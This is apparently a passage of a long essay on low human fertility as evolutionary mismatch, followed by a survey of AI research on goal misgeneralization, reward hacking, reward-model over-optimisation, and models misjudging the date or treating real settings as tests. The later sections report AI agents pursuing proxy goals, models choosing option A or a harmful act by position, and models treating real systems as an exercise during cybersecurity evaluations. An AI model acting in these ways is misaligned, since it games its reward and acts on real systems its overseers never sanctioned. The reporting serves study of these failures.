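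Voronoi's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* uses UN projections and puts the world fertility rate for 2025 at 2.2, down from almost 5 in 1950. *Fertility Rate by Country & Personal Calculator 2026*, also using UN data, counts 99 of 194 countries below replacement. Chad has the highest rate, at 6.02. MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026) lists the UN's 2026 estimates for the twenty largest economies, and only Saudi Arabia is above 2.1. The rate is 1.93 in India, 1.64 in France, 1.62 in the United States, 1.23 in Japan, 1.03 in China and 0.76 in South Korea. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* claims that the world has already dropped below replacement. The UN's figure of 2.2 suggests it has not, but the difference is small, because replacement is somewhat above 2.1 in countries where many children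 die young.

National counts can differ from the UN's figures for the most recent years, which are projections that Pew Research Center describes as the mean of many thousands of simulations. South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 in 2023, then the lowest in the world, and rose to 0.80 in 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again*. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports a rate of 0.9 for the third quarter of 2026. Even at that rate, each generation would be less than half the size of the one before.

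The total fertility rate also depends on when women have children. If many women postpone births, the rate falls for some years even if they eventually have as many children as earlier women did. Changes in timing may explain some of South Korea's fall and recovery. The statistics ministry attributes the rise in births to more marriages, more people in their thirties and more favourable attitudes to having children. Having more people in their thirties raises the number of births but hardly affects the fertility rate, which is calculated from births per woman at each age.

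### Wealth without more children

Animals usually reproduce more when they have more resources. In most of Europe, however, families shrank from more than five children to fewer than three between the later nineteenth century and about 1970, while living standards rose (*Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*).

In 1986, Daniel Vining challenged evolutionary accounts of human behaviour. According to Liu and Lummaa (2013), he argued that high-status families in societies with low or falling fertility did not use their greater resources to have more children. In many pre-industrial societies, by contrast, richer men did have more children. If people were disposed to leave as many descendants as they could, the rich should still have the largest families.

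Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, examined where the old link between men's social status and their number of children breaks down. In a representative sample of men from an industrial society, status did not correlate with number of children. But it correlated strongly with the number they could have been expected to father, estimated from how often they had sex, and accounted for as much as 62 per cent of the variation in that estimate. Higher status apparently still led to more sex, which no longer resulted in more children.

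### Rival explanations

Pérusse's result fits the simplest account, in which people evolved to want sex, status and the care of children, but not any particular number of descendants. Those desires were enough to produce children while sex regularly led to pregnancy. Contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without having children, and one or two children may satisfy the desire to care for them. This is a misresponse in the sense used earlier, because couples who use contraception know what it does. If this account is right, births should fall when couples get an effective way to prevent them, even if their sex lives stay the same. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, observes that many evolutionary psychologists take this view but have done almost no theoretical work to develop it.

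Another explanation is that parents now invest more in each child. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, argue that humans evolved as foragers whose skills took many years to learn, so parents became sensitive to how much teaching and support would help a child. The number of children then depends on a simple division:

number of children = resources for raising children / investment per child

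Parents who have 100 units of resources and spend 20 on each child can raise five. If their resources double but they now think each child needs 100, they will have two. Higher income leads to smaller families whenever the investment parents think worthwhile in each child rises faster than their income. Lower child mortality also reduces family size, since parents can expect nearly every child to need the full investment and are less likely to lose what they have invested.

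Foragers did not have to make this calculation consciously. Breastfeeding suppresses ovulation, and a well-fed woman conceives more easily than a hungry one, so a family's food supply influenced the spacing of births. Kaplan and colleagues argue that no comparable mechanism adjusts fertility to money or land. A rich woman's disposition to invest in her children, however, does respond to a labour market in which education can pay off almost without limit.

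Their theory predicts that fertility will fall as education matters more for wages, and that the educated will have the fewest children. American data fit both predictions. Men with graduate degrees earned about 2.3 times as much as men with an elementary education in 1958, and more than 3.5 times as much by 1990. Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those who had not finished high school had an average of 2.77 children, and those with graduate degrees had 1.43. These figures do not show that education caused the difference, because women who want few children may be more likely to stay in education.

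In theories of cultural transmission, a preference for small families can pass between friends or from a teacher to a whole class, whereas genes pass only from parents to children. People who give up having a large family to gain a prominent position may be more visible than parents of eight, and others who copy their way of life may also copy their family size. The preference can therefore spread even though the people who hold it have fewer children. Colleran describes a model by Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman in which parents pass on a slight preference for education. As average education rises, children learn more from teachers and other adults outside the family, and small-family norms spread faster than they could from parent to child.

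Lesley Newson and colleagues propose a different cultural mechanism. They suggest that relatives give one another slightly more encouragement to have children than unrelated people do. As people move away for work and school, they talk less with relatives, and over generations the norm shifts toward smaller families. Cultural theories in general predict that fertility decline will spread along lines of language, religion and social contact, and that isolated groups will keep having large families. Old Order Anabaptists such as the Amish, who have high fertility in the low-fertility United States, fit this prediction.

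A fourth possibility is that people want more children but cannot afford or manage them. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* notes that in modernising societies children no longer do productive work that could offset part of their cost, and fewer relatives are available to help care for them. Kaplan and colleagues add that people who delay having children until they have finished their training and found a suitable partner may wait too long to have the family they wanted. If such constraints are the main cause, births should rise when children become cheaper or easier to combine with work, and many people should report having fewer children than they want.

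These explanations are hard to separate, because a couple who copy successful neighbours and a couple who work out the cost of schooling may both stop at two children. Colleran points out that education fits several theories. It raises wages, takes up fertile years and exposes people to new ideas, so a correlation between schooling and small families is weak evidence for any one theory.

### Small families before modern contraceptives

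France provides a test because its fertility began to fall before modern contraceptives were available. Kaplan and colleagues date a detectable decline to the beginning of the nineteenth century in France, and to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe. Manufacturers did not make rubber condoms until the middle of the nineteenth century, and the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960.

French couples relied largely on withdrawal, a method that Colleran says has been critical in many fertility declines. She thinks all populations have probably tried to control their reproduction in some way. In Europe, families with property delayed marriage and sent some of their children to monasteries and nunneries. Parents in classical antiquity abandoned unwanted infants. Breastfeeding also spaced births, whether or not people intended it to. Aristocratic women who gave their babies to wet nurses could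 give birth almost every year, while the wet nurses gave birth about every four years.

Modern contraceptives were therefore not necessary for the decline. Withdrawal also separates sex from births, but it takes effort and self-control every time, so the couples who practised it must have had a reason to want fewer children, which the desire for sex alone cannot explain. The pill changed the outcome for couples with no strong wish either way. Couples who were careless with withdrawal often had a child, whereas a woman on the pill has to stop taking it before she can conceive. Modern methods probably made small families easier to achieve and more common without creating the original wish for them. Using contraception also does not always mean having few children. Colleran notes that women in sub-Saharan Africa who use it often have more children than those who don't, because couples can also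 use it to space births.

France's decline is also hard to explain by schooling and wages. England industrialised first, but its birth rate fell generations after France's. France was still mostly rural when its decline began, and mass schooling came later. But parents can also invest in children by leaving them land. In the 1790s the revolutionary government required parents to divide their property equally among their children. Victor Gay, Paula Gobbi and Marc Goñi found that fertility then fell in areas where a single heir had previously taken the estate, as one would expect if parents were trying to keep farms from being split into pieces too small to be useful.

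Culture seems to have mattered too. Guillaume Daudin, Raphaël Franck and Hillel Rapoport found that fertility fell more in French regions that sent many migrants to places with low fertility, especially Paris. The migrants probably passed the idea of smaller families back home. Colleran describes a similar pattern elsewhere, with fertility decline starting in more educated groups and then reaching their neighbours at lower and lower levels of economic development. If the causes were purely economic, each group's fertility should fall only after its own circumstances had changed.

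But the idea that everyone copied the elite has exceptions. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* uses adult height as a measure of living standards in a small rural area. Short parents, who were generally poorer, were more likely to limit their families by stopping after a certain number of births, and children in families that did so grew taller on average. The study suggests that tight household budgets may have been reason enough to have fewer children. Most cultural models assume that high-status people are the first to have small families, and Colleran criticises these models for not explaining why.

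Marriages in South Korea fell by 11.7 per cent in September 2026 compared with a year earlier. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Births jump at record pace, putting fertility rate back in 0.9 range* reports that a ministry official thinks couples are delaying registration until a marriage subsidy begins the following year. If so, couples are responding to money by changing when they register a marriage, which is much easier to change than how many children they have.

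The evidence supports several causes, whose importance varies by place. Cost, inheritance and schooling gave people reasons to have fewer children, social contact spread the practice, and modern contraceptives made it easy. These explanations must all assume that any desire humans have for many descendants is too weak to overcome these influences, since many people could afford more children than they have.

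### Counting grandchildren and great-grandchildren

A small family would not reduce fitness if the children became so much richer or better educated that they had more children themselves, and the lineage eventually overtook those of larger families. Several theoretical models support this possibility, which researchers can test only by counting later descendants.

If people in the next generation have 1.8 children on average, a couple with two children can expect 3.6 grandchildren and a couple with four can expect 7.2. For the smaller family to have as many grandchildren as the larger one, its two children would need to have 3.6 children each, twice the average.

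In a 1995 study of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues tested whether having fewer children leads to more grandchildren. They found that the men with the most children, more than twelve, also had the most grandchildren, yet the most common number of children was two. Children from large families had less education and lower incomes, but did not have fewer children themselves. The study counted only two generations of descendants, and its sample may not have been representative because the researchers recruited the men opportunistically.

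Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed families for longer. They used Swedish national registers to trace the descendants of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and could follow 96 per cent of the original group. By 2009, when the tracing ended, the grandchildren's generation was essentially complete and great-grandchildren were still being born.

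Some descendants were still young, so a count would have missed the children they had yet to have. Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant could expect, given age, sex and existing children, and multiplied this by the share of the descendant's genes inherited from the original person. A child's expected future births count for a half, a grandchild's for a quarter and a great-grandchild's for an eighth. The sum estimates how often living descendants will pass that person's genes on to new children, assuming Swedish birth and death rates stay as they were in 2009.

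Small families brought economic advantages. People from families with one or two children got school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The advantage was greater in families that were already well off. Much of it lasted, in weaker form, among the grandchildren and great-grandchildren of the couples in the study who had few children.

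But the advantages did not produce more descendants. Estimated fitness rose almost linearly with the number of children across the whole range, whereas it would have fallen at the high end if an intermediate number had been best. The number of children that maximized fitness was far above the average of 1.7. People who grew up in families of seven or more even had slightly higher estimated fitness than those from families of one or two.

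The study also qualifies Vining's claim. In the original group, people from high-status families, especially men, had more children than others, because men from poorer families were more likely to remain childless. This advantage disappeared in later generations. By 2009 high-status families had fewer of the most recent descendants, but much of that difference arose because they had their children later.

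Goodman and colleagues' results count strongly against the view that having fewer children leads to more descendants in the long run. Smaller families could have had this effect by improving children's wealth, education or survival. Wealth and education did improve, but this did not lead to more descendants. Survival could hardly improve further because nearly every Swedish child already lived to adulthood. Conditions were different in Finland in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern health care. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) used church registers covering three generations of Finns from that period and reports evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children did.

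The Swedish study covers one cohort in a country with little inequality and generous public services, and it includes no genetic data. A severe crisis could still favour wealthy lineages by killing mostly poor people. However, Colleran notes that theorists who modelled such situations found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which late-breeding families with few children outlast early-breeding families with many. Anyone who claims that today's small families are a successful long-term reproductive strategy now bears the burden of proof.

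*The reproductive ecology of industrial societies* argues that researchers must measure fertility and other components of fitness to establish a mismatch here, rather than assume one from small family sizes. The Albuquerque and Swedish studies make these measurements, and few other claimed cases of human mismatch have comparable evidence.

### Whether selection will raise fertility again

If people with more children leave more descendants, and children tend to resemble their parents, selection should gradually favour dispositions that lead to larger families. The breeder's equation from the spider mite experiment, R = h²S, gives an estimate of how quickly this could happen.

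Suppose ten women have 16 children between them. Three have none, one has one, four have two, one has three and one has four. The average woman has 1.6 children. But if one asks each of the 16 children how many children their mother had, the average answer is about 2.6, because large families contribute more children to the sample. The difference of about 1.0 is S, the gap between the average parent, counted once for each child, and the average woman. In general, S equals the variance in family size divided by the mean, so:

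change in average family size per generation = heritability × variance / mean

If heritability is 0.1 and the variance in number of children equals the mean, the average rises by 0.1 child per generation. Going from 1.6 to 2.1 children then takes five generations, or about 150 years, if nothing else changes.

This is faster than in the earlier example of a shifted optimum, where people far from the optimum lost only a little fitness. Here selection acts directly on family size, so each additional child adds fully to a parent's fitness.

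The variance in number of children can differ from the mean. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that a cohort of Chilean women averaged 2.665 children, with a standard deviation of 1.361. The variance is therefore about 1.85, or 0.7 of the mean. At that ratio, a heritability of 0.1 adds only 0.07 child per generation, and the same rise takes a little over seven generations, or about 215 years.

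Heritability is harder to estimate, because parents pass on wealth, religion and habits as well as genes. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites early correlations of 0.04 to 0.21 between the family sizes of British upper-class mothers and their daughters. If genes were the only reason for the resemblance, heritability would be about twice the correlation, or 0.08 to 0.42. Similar upbringings probably explain some of the resemblance, so heritability could be lower.

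*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) added the heritability of fertility to the UN's population projections. According to Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the model used a heritability of 0.3 and generations of 30 years, and assumed that average fertility would otherwise soon stop falling, close to replacement. In the model, world fertility starts to rise again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman in 2100, compared with 1.82 without heritability. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* finds the idea highly plausible but notes that its assumptions are strong.

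The assumption about the non-genetic part of the trend matters most. A genetic increase of 0.1 or even 0.3 child per generation is small compared with the changes that culture and economics can produce. South Korea's rate rose by 0.09 in the year to the third quarter of 2026, almost as much as selection adds in a generation in the example above, and it had earlier fallen by far more. If non-genetic causes keep lowering fertility by more than selection raises it, the average will continue to fall. In a reply on Overcoming Bias, one of the paper's two authors conceded that it is fair to ask whether fertility will rebound above replacement and that researchers need to study how culture and heritability interact.

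First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up* quotes an earlier working paper in which Collins and Oliver Richards proposed that a then-recent rise in developed countries was the start of a broad increase toward above-replacement fertility. Rates have since fallen in Britain, the United States and France, where the rate was about 2.0 in 2010 and is now 1.64. This decline does not refute the long-term argument, because selection could be raising fertility while other causes lower it by more, but it shows that a short-term recovery is easily mistaken for the start of an evolutionary one.

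Heritability may also change. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the link between the size of a woman's childhood family and her own number of children weakened by half from the generation of the late 1920s to that of the 1960s, after adjusting for social and economic differences. Most earlier studies in developed countries found that the link stayed the same or grew stronger, so France may be an exception. But a forecast that holds heritability fixed for a century assumes that the same dispositions will keep producing large families while contraception, work and marriage all change.

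Colleran describes models by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which children inherit a preference for many or few children from their parents, but can also copy how other people live. At the start, 80 per cent of the population prefers few children. In the first model, parents pass on their preferences faithfully, and large families always take over in the end. In the second, people have several preferences that affect fertility and can acquire ones their parents did not have. Small families can then persist, as long as society keeps producing new ways of life that lead to them. Each new way of life draws in some descendants of large families before selection has finished responding to the previous one.

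Arenberg and colleagues (2022) also dispute forecasts that transmission from parents to children will restore population growth. Selection can raise average fertility above replacement only if some group keeps having more than enough children to replace itself and enough of those children keep its way of life. Suppose women in a religious community have three children each, but half of the children leave and adopt the small families of the surrounding society. Only 1.5 children per woman remain, so the community shrinks even though its fertility is well above the replacement level of 2.1.

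A lasting return to larger families is therefore possible but far from certain. If it happens, selection will probably have favoured different dispositions from those that led to reproduction in the past. A strong desire for sex used to lead to children almost automatically. It no longer does where contraception is easy to get, so selection there should favour people who want children for their own sake, start having them early or belong to communities that expect them.

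### Genes, people and societies

Having few children can lower a person's genetic fitness without harming the person. A woman who has one child because she wants one has satisfied her own wishes, and she does not have to care about her inclusive fitness. Her child may also do better at school than it would have with six siblings. Her case can count as mismatch under both definitions, since the dispositions that used to produce many descendants now produce few, and in the Swedish study fewer children did mean lower long-term fitness. Unlike the appetite for sugar, a preference for small families may even pass the strict test for an evolutionary trap, because people choose an option that leaves fewer descendants over one that would leave more. But they are not deceived in the way a mayfly is when it mistakes asphalt for water.

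The judgement is different for people who wanted more children than they had. Kaplan and colleagues think much below-replacement fertility comes from educated people who delay parenthood until their fertility has declined. If they are right, many of those people have suffered a loss by their own standards. Better information about age and fertility, or careers that are easier to combine with young children, could help them whether or not they passed on more of their genes.

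When most people have small families, a society has fewer workers for each old person who depends on them, and its population shrinks without enough immigration. Births in South Korea have risen for 27 months in a row, but deaths still exceeded births by 15,957 in the third quarter of 2026. Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink* calculates that fertility would have to rise to 2.3 children per woman within a few decades, and stay there, to stop the decline without implausible gains in life expectancy or immigration. A government may have good reason to make parenthood easier, but that does not mean the couples who stopped at one child chose wrongly.

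A shrinking population also does not put everyone at a genetic disadvantage. A South Korean woman with three children increases her share of the next generation even as the country's population falls, while a woman with two children in a fast-growing country may see her share fall. Natural selection depends on these relative differences, whereas pension systems depend on the total number of people. Low fertility can therefore be an evolutionary mismatch and a serious problem for a country even if no one has made a mistake.

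## Trained AI systems that kept an old disposition in a new setting

Researchers can choose an AI system's training environment, change one thing about it afterwards, and run the same trained system in both settings. They can't raise the same people once with contraception and once without it, which is one reason the causes of falling birth rates remain in dispute.

### An agent that ran past the coin

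*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, to train a program called an agent. Only the coin earned reward. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

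This is goal misgeneralization, in which an AI competently pursues, in a new setting, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other.

A success rate alone can hide a wrong goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 per cent because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and holes. A low score can also result from a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax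 Regret* (2025) reports a check for this in similar games, and its results suggest that the failing agents were still capable enough to pursue the proxy goal.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent had learned to move right or to reach the end wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The agent consisted of an "actor" that selects moves and a "critic" that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The same reward had produced different proxies for the coin in the actor and the critic.

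Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variation reduced it further. But small variations may not be enough. In a maze game where the reward was cheese, the researchers varied the cheese's position around the upper right corner during training. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

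Another game that Langosco and colleagues used resembles the human appetite for sugar. The agent earned reward only by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key helped it earn more. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for before opening the last chests. Langosco and colleagues compare proxies for reward, such as collecting keys, to people's concern with food and love rather than the number of their descendants, though how far the comparison with evolution can predict such failures is disputed.

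### Shields after the monsters were gone

In the coin and key games, the researchers rearranged the levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose surroundings changed only because it ran for longer. The agent moved around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact.

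The agent trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. It then ran for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early on, after which shields were useless. This agent still collected shields when it could have collected more apples, though it favored shields less strongly than before. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, some of which included a period without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

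The agent's own success had made its disposition obsolete. The same could happen to an AI trained to deal with a danger and kept in service after it has removed that danger.

Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than random movement would have. The agent's input included the penalties it was receiving, so it had the information it needed to stop. This is a closer parallel to an AI trained to obey, because following was useful only while the guide was good. The examples in the paper show that misgeneralization can happen, but many were deliberately designed to produce it, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

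### Language models that answered "A"

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can acquire equally crude dispositions. For *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used them to train ten models. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the 1,266 training questions, while the researchers shuffled the options in the other. In both versions, every rewarded answer was correct.

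They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. After training on the shuffled version, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67 per cent correctly. After training on the version where A was always right, it chose A about 99 per cent of the time and answered about 26 per cent correctly, little better than guessing. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy, but Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82 to 31 per cent, so size alone does not explain which models kept their accuracy. All ten models are fairly small, and the result may not extend to the largest systems.

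Some models still wrote out mathematical reasoning that reached the right number, then selected A regardless. How often this happened is uncertain, because estimates depend heavily on the measure. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was 19 per cent of answers when measured by checking the last number in the reasoning, and 66 per cent when a language model acted as judge.

The habit also spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to choose between a harmful act and honest work, sampling 50 answers for each order of the options. The model chose the harmful act in 84 per cent of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. This was only one question, but the difference shows that the model had learned to favour a position rather than harmful acts.

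Developers usually train a language model in several stages. In small agents trained this way, a later stage can add a disposition without removing the old one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 agents in simple mazes to fetch one coloured shape and then another, along with 12 that learned only one. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in 276 combinations. Features of the first goal still attracted the agents after the second stage, even if the second goal did not share them. If the goals did share a feature, such as shape, the agents gave less weight to what was new in the second.

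### When a higher score means lower quality

In the experiments described so far, the reward was correct. Developers of language models often have to use a reward model trained on human comparisons instead. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise of this approach, which is that raising the learned reward should also raise the true reward if the learned reward is a good proxy for it.

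A reward model can fail in much the way a gull chick's pecking does when the chick meets a supernormal stimulus. The reward model learned from a limited range of outputs, and training then searches for whatever it scores highest, which may lie well outside that range. Tinbergen and Perdeck had to devise their supernormal stimulus, a striped rod, themselves, but the training procedure finds its equivalent automatically. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the learned score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

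The original measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues. Real quality is hard to measure, so they let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. They then trained language models against proxy reward models and compared the two scores. As training continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, it followed a simple curve:

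gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data, and the starting model's score is set at zero. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

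Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. The gold score is 1.00 at d = 1, peaks at about 1.36 near d = 2.7, and falls to 0.98 at d = 5. At about d = 7.4 it returns to its starting value of zero, and further training makes the model worse than it was at the start. A developer who saw only the proxy score would not see this decline.

A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score the model reached at a given distance from that point. Larger language models also over-optimised about as much as smaller ones.

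Some newer methods train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, much as the beetle prefers the larger of any two objects. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

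*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the problem as open. It criticises much earlier work for taking the proxy as given, without asking how far a model can safely move given the human comparisons behind that proxy. Until that limit is known, a developer has to keep checking quality independently to know when to stop optimizing.

A learned reward can also keep an agent from reaching its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder to get a key. The learned reward gave points for reaching the top of the ladder because success usually followed. Finishing the level would have stopped the points, so the agent, like the beetles on their bottles, stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

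### Models that take the present for the past

A language model learns from text written before a certain date, but people use it for months or years afterwards. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure what year models take it to be. They asked the models directly, and they had them continue sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" to see which verb came next. If "was" is more likely than "is" or "will", the model treats that year as past. Across 13 models that had not yet been trained as assistants, the present implied by the verbs was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

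The researchers then tried to update the year. One small model had learned to use a date in its instructions. When given a new date, it named the right year in 94.6 per cent of 351 tests, but its verbs matched that year in only 1.7 per cent. Further training on text with shifted dates changed the year that models named, but the verbs matched exactly in only one of eight models. Direct edits to the weights could change either measure, but no edit changed both. Larger models did somewhat better, though even the best, Qwen3.5-27B, shifted its verbs correctly for only 53 per cent of the years.

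A wrong tense does little harm by itself, but a developer who checks the update by asking the model for the year would conclude that the update had worked, even though the old assumption remained elsewhere in the model.

According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025, and it kept answering that the year was 2024, the last year in its training data. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that its replies accused him of trickery until it had access to live information.

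Even with search results, Gemini 3 Pro still tended to assume that the present was hypothetical. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) describes asking the model in February 2026 who led the American Department of War. It gave a reasonable answer, but its reasoning had described genuine news from 2026 as "alternate reality or satire". The model nearly always reached a sensible answer, after much wasted work on what it treated as a hypothetical world.

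### Real surroundings treated as a test

In some of its reasoning, Gemini 3 went further and explained the unfamiliar date as part of a test. When jefftk asked about a real broadcast by the vice president, the model described the search results in its reasoning as "almost certainly simulated". *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a conversation in which the model denied in its reasoning that Gemini 3 existed.

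This disposition may arise because exercises make up much of a model's later training, so the assumption "this is an exercise" is usually correct there. Suppose that 99 of every 100 situations in training are exercises, and that some clue is five times as likely to appear in a real situation as in an exercise. Even when the clue appears, the chance of an exercise is still about 95 per cent. If half the situations in deployment are real, the same clue should reduce that chance to about 17 per cent. A model that still relied on the training proportions would dismiss good evidence that a situation was real. It is unknown whether this explains what Gemini 3 did.

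The error can have consequences outside a conversation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models that were wrongly told they were in a simulation treated real systems as part of an exercise, and that one of them took the 2026 date as proof that the setting was staged. The reasoning about the date is stronger evidence of a disposition left by training than the rest of this behavior, much of which the false instructions could explain.

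### Misreadings and misresponses

Mistakes about the date or about being in a test are misrepresentations, because the model misreads its situation. Over-optimisation is also a misrepresentation, because the reward model scores poor outputs as good ones. The agent with the misleading partner is probably another example, since it treated a bad guide as a good one. Live information corrected Gemini 3's answers about the year, as expected with a misreading.

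The agents that collected useless shields and keys are better described as showing misresponse. The shield-collecting agent could see the whole grid and that it had no monsters, although this does not prove that its network used that information. The models that solved a problem and then selected A are a clearer case. If their written reasoning reflects how they arrived at the number, more information about the mathematics would not have helped them.

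The CoinRun agent made both kinds of error. Its critic wrongly treated the end wall as a sign of reward, and its actor ran right even though that no longer led to the coin.

### How long it took to notice and repair

In the experiments, researchers noticed the failures quickly because they had changed the setting themselves and knew the intended goal. Repair could also be quick. Retraining the CoinRun agent on more varied levels takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

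Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair their agent without giving it any reward in the new levels. Their program compared images from 50 of those levels with the training data and proposed two possible goals, going right and getting the coin. A person only had to pick one. After 100,000 more steps of training, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, up from 59.13. A company that employs some of the researchers owns the method, which makes the result harder for others to check.

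Mishra and colleagues trained their biased models for 200 more steps with shuffled answer options. Some recovered almost completely on mathematics, but two of the three trained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A for about 84 per cent of 50 questions on other subjects. Testing on mathematics alone can therefore overstate how well retraining removed the bias.

Faults in systems already in use lasted longer. Before Gemini 3's release, Karpathy noticed that it got the year wrong, and jefftk still saw the mistake often nearly three months later. Live search had made most answers acceptable without fixing the cause, and not every product benefited from it. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reports that Google's coding agent invented web links and treated 2026 as the future, while the general chatbot supplied current links. Anthropic found its incidents on 24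 July 2026, a day after it began searching its records, but the earliest dated from April. It stopped the evaluations at once and said it would do more training on the behaviour.

In every case, the setting changed because the system was given a new task or because a year or two had passed, not centuries. The people who repaired the systems still knew what each one was for and could retrain or replace it.

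Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a change that developers might not foresee. An assistant that learned before the Covid-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings with friends might keep booking restaurants during it, although she would now prefer video calls. Training data always reflects many conditions that stay constant, such as the absence of a world war or a cheap supply of clean water. Researchers could correct the CoinRun agent by moving a few coins because they already knew that the coin would move, but developers cannot add examples of a change that nobody has thought of.

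## Does human evolution show how training shapes an AI's dispositions?

The CoinRun agent shows that a trained system can go on pursuing the wrong goal in a new setting, but a small agent in a simple game can't show how often this will happen to far more capable systems. Some writers on AI risk look for that evidence in human evolution, which produced highly capable creatures by a long process of trial and error. Their argument runs as follows:

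1. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness.
2. The humans it produced came to want other things, such as sweet food, sex and friendship.
3. When people's options widened, pursuing those things stopped serving fitness.
4. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the ways that matter here.
5. A trained AI will therefore want something other than what its developers trained it for.

A weak version of the conclusion is that a trained AI may have goals other than those it was trained for, so success in training does not determine how it will behave elsewhere. A strong version is that it very probably will have such goals, and that the consequences for people will be disastrous. Kaj Sotala, who has criticised the argument at length, accepts the weak version but thinks many statements of the argument shift from it to the strong one.

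### From learned optimisers to squirrels

A 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument much of its vocabulary. Training searches for a system that scores well, and sometimes the system it finds also searches for actions that achieve some goal. Hubinger and colleagues called such a system a mesa-optimiser. Its goal may differ from the one behind the training score. Humans are an example, since natural selection produced brains that make plans, but people seldom plan for the sake of their genes. This example supports only the weak conclusion that such a difference is possible.

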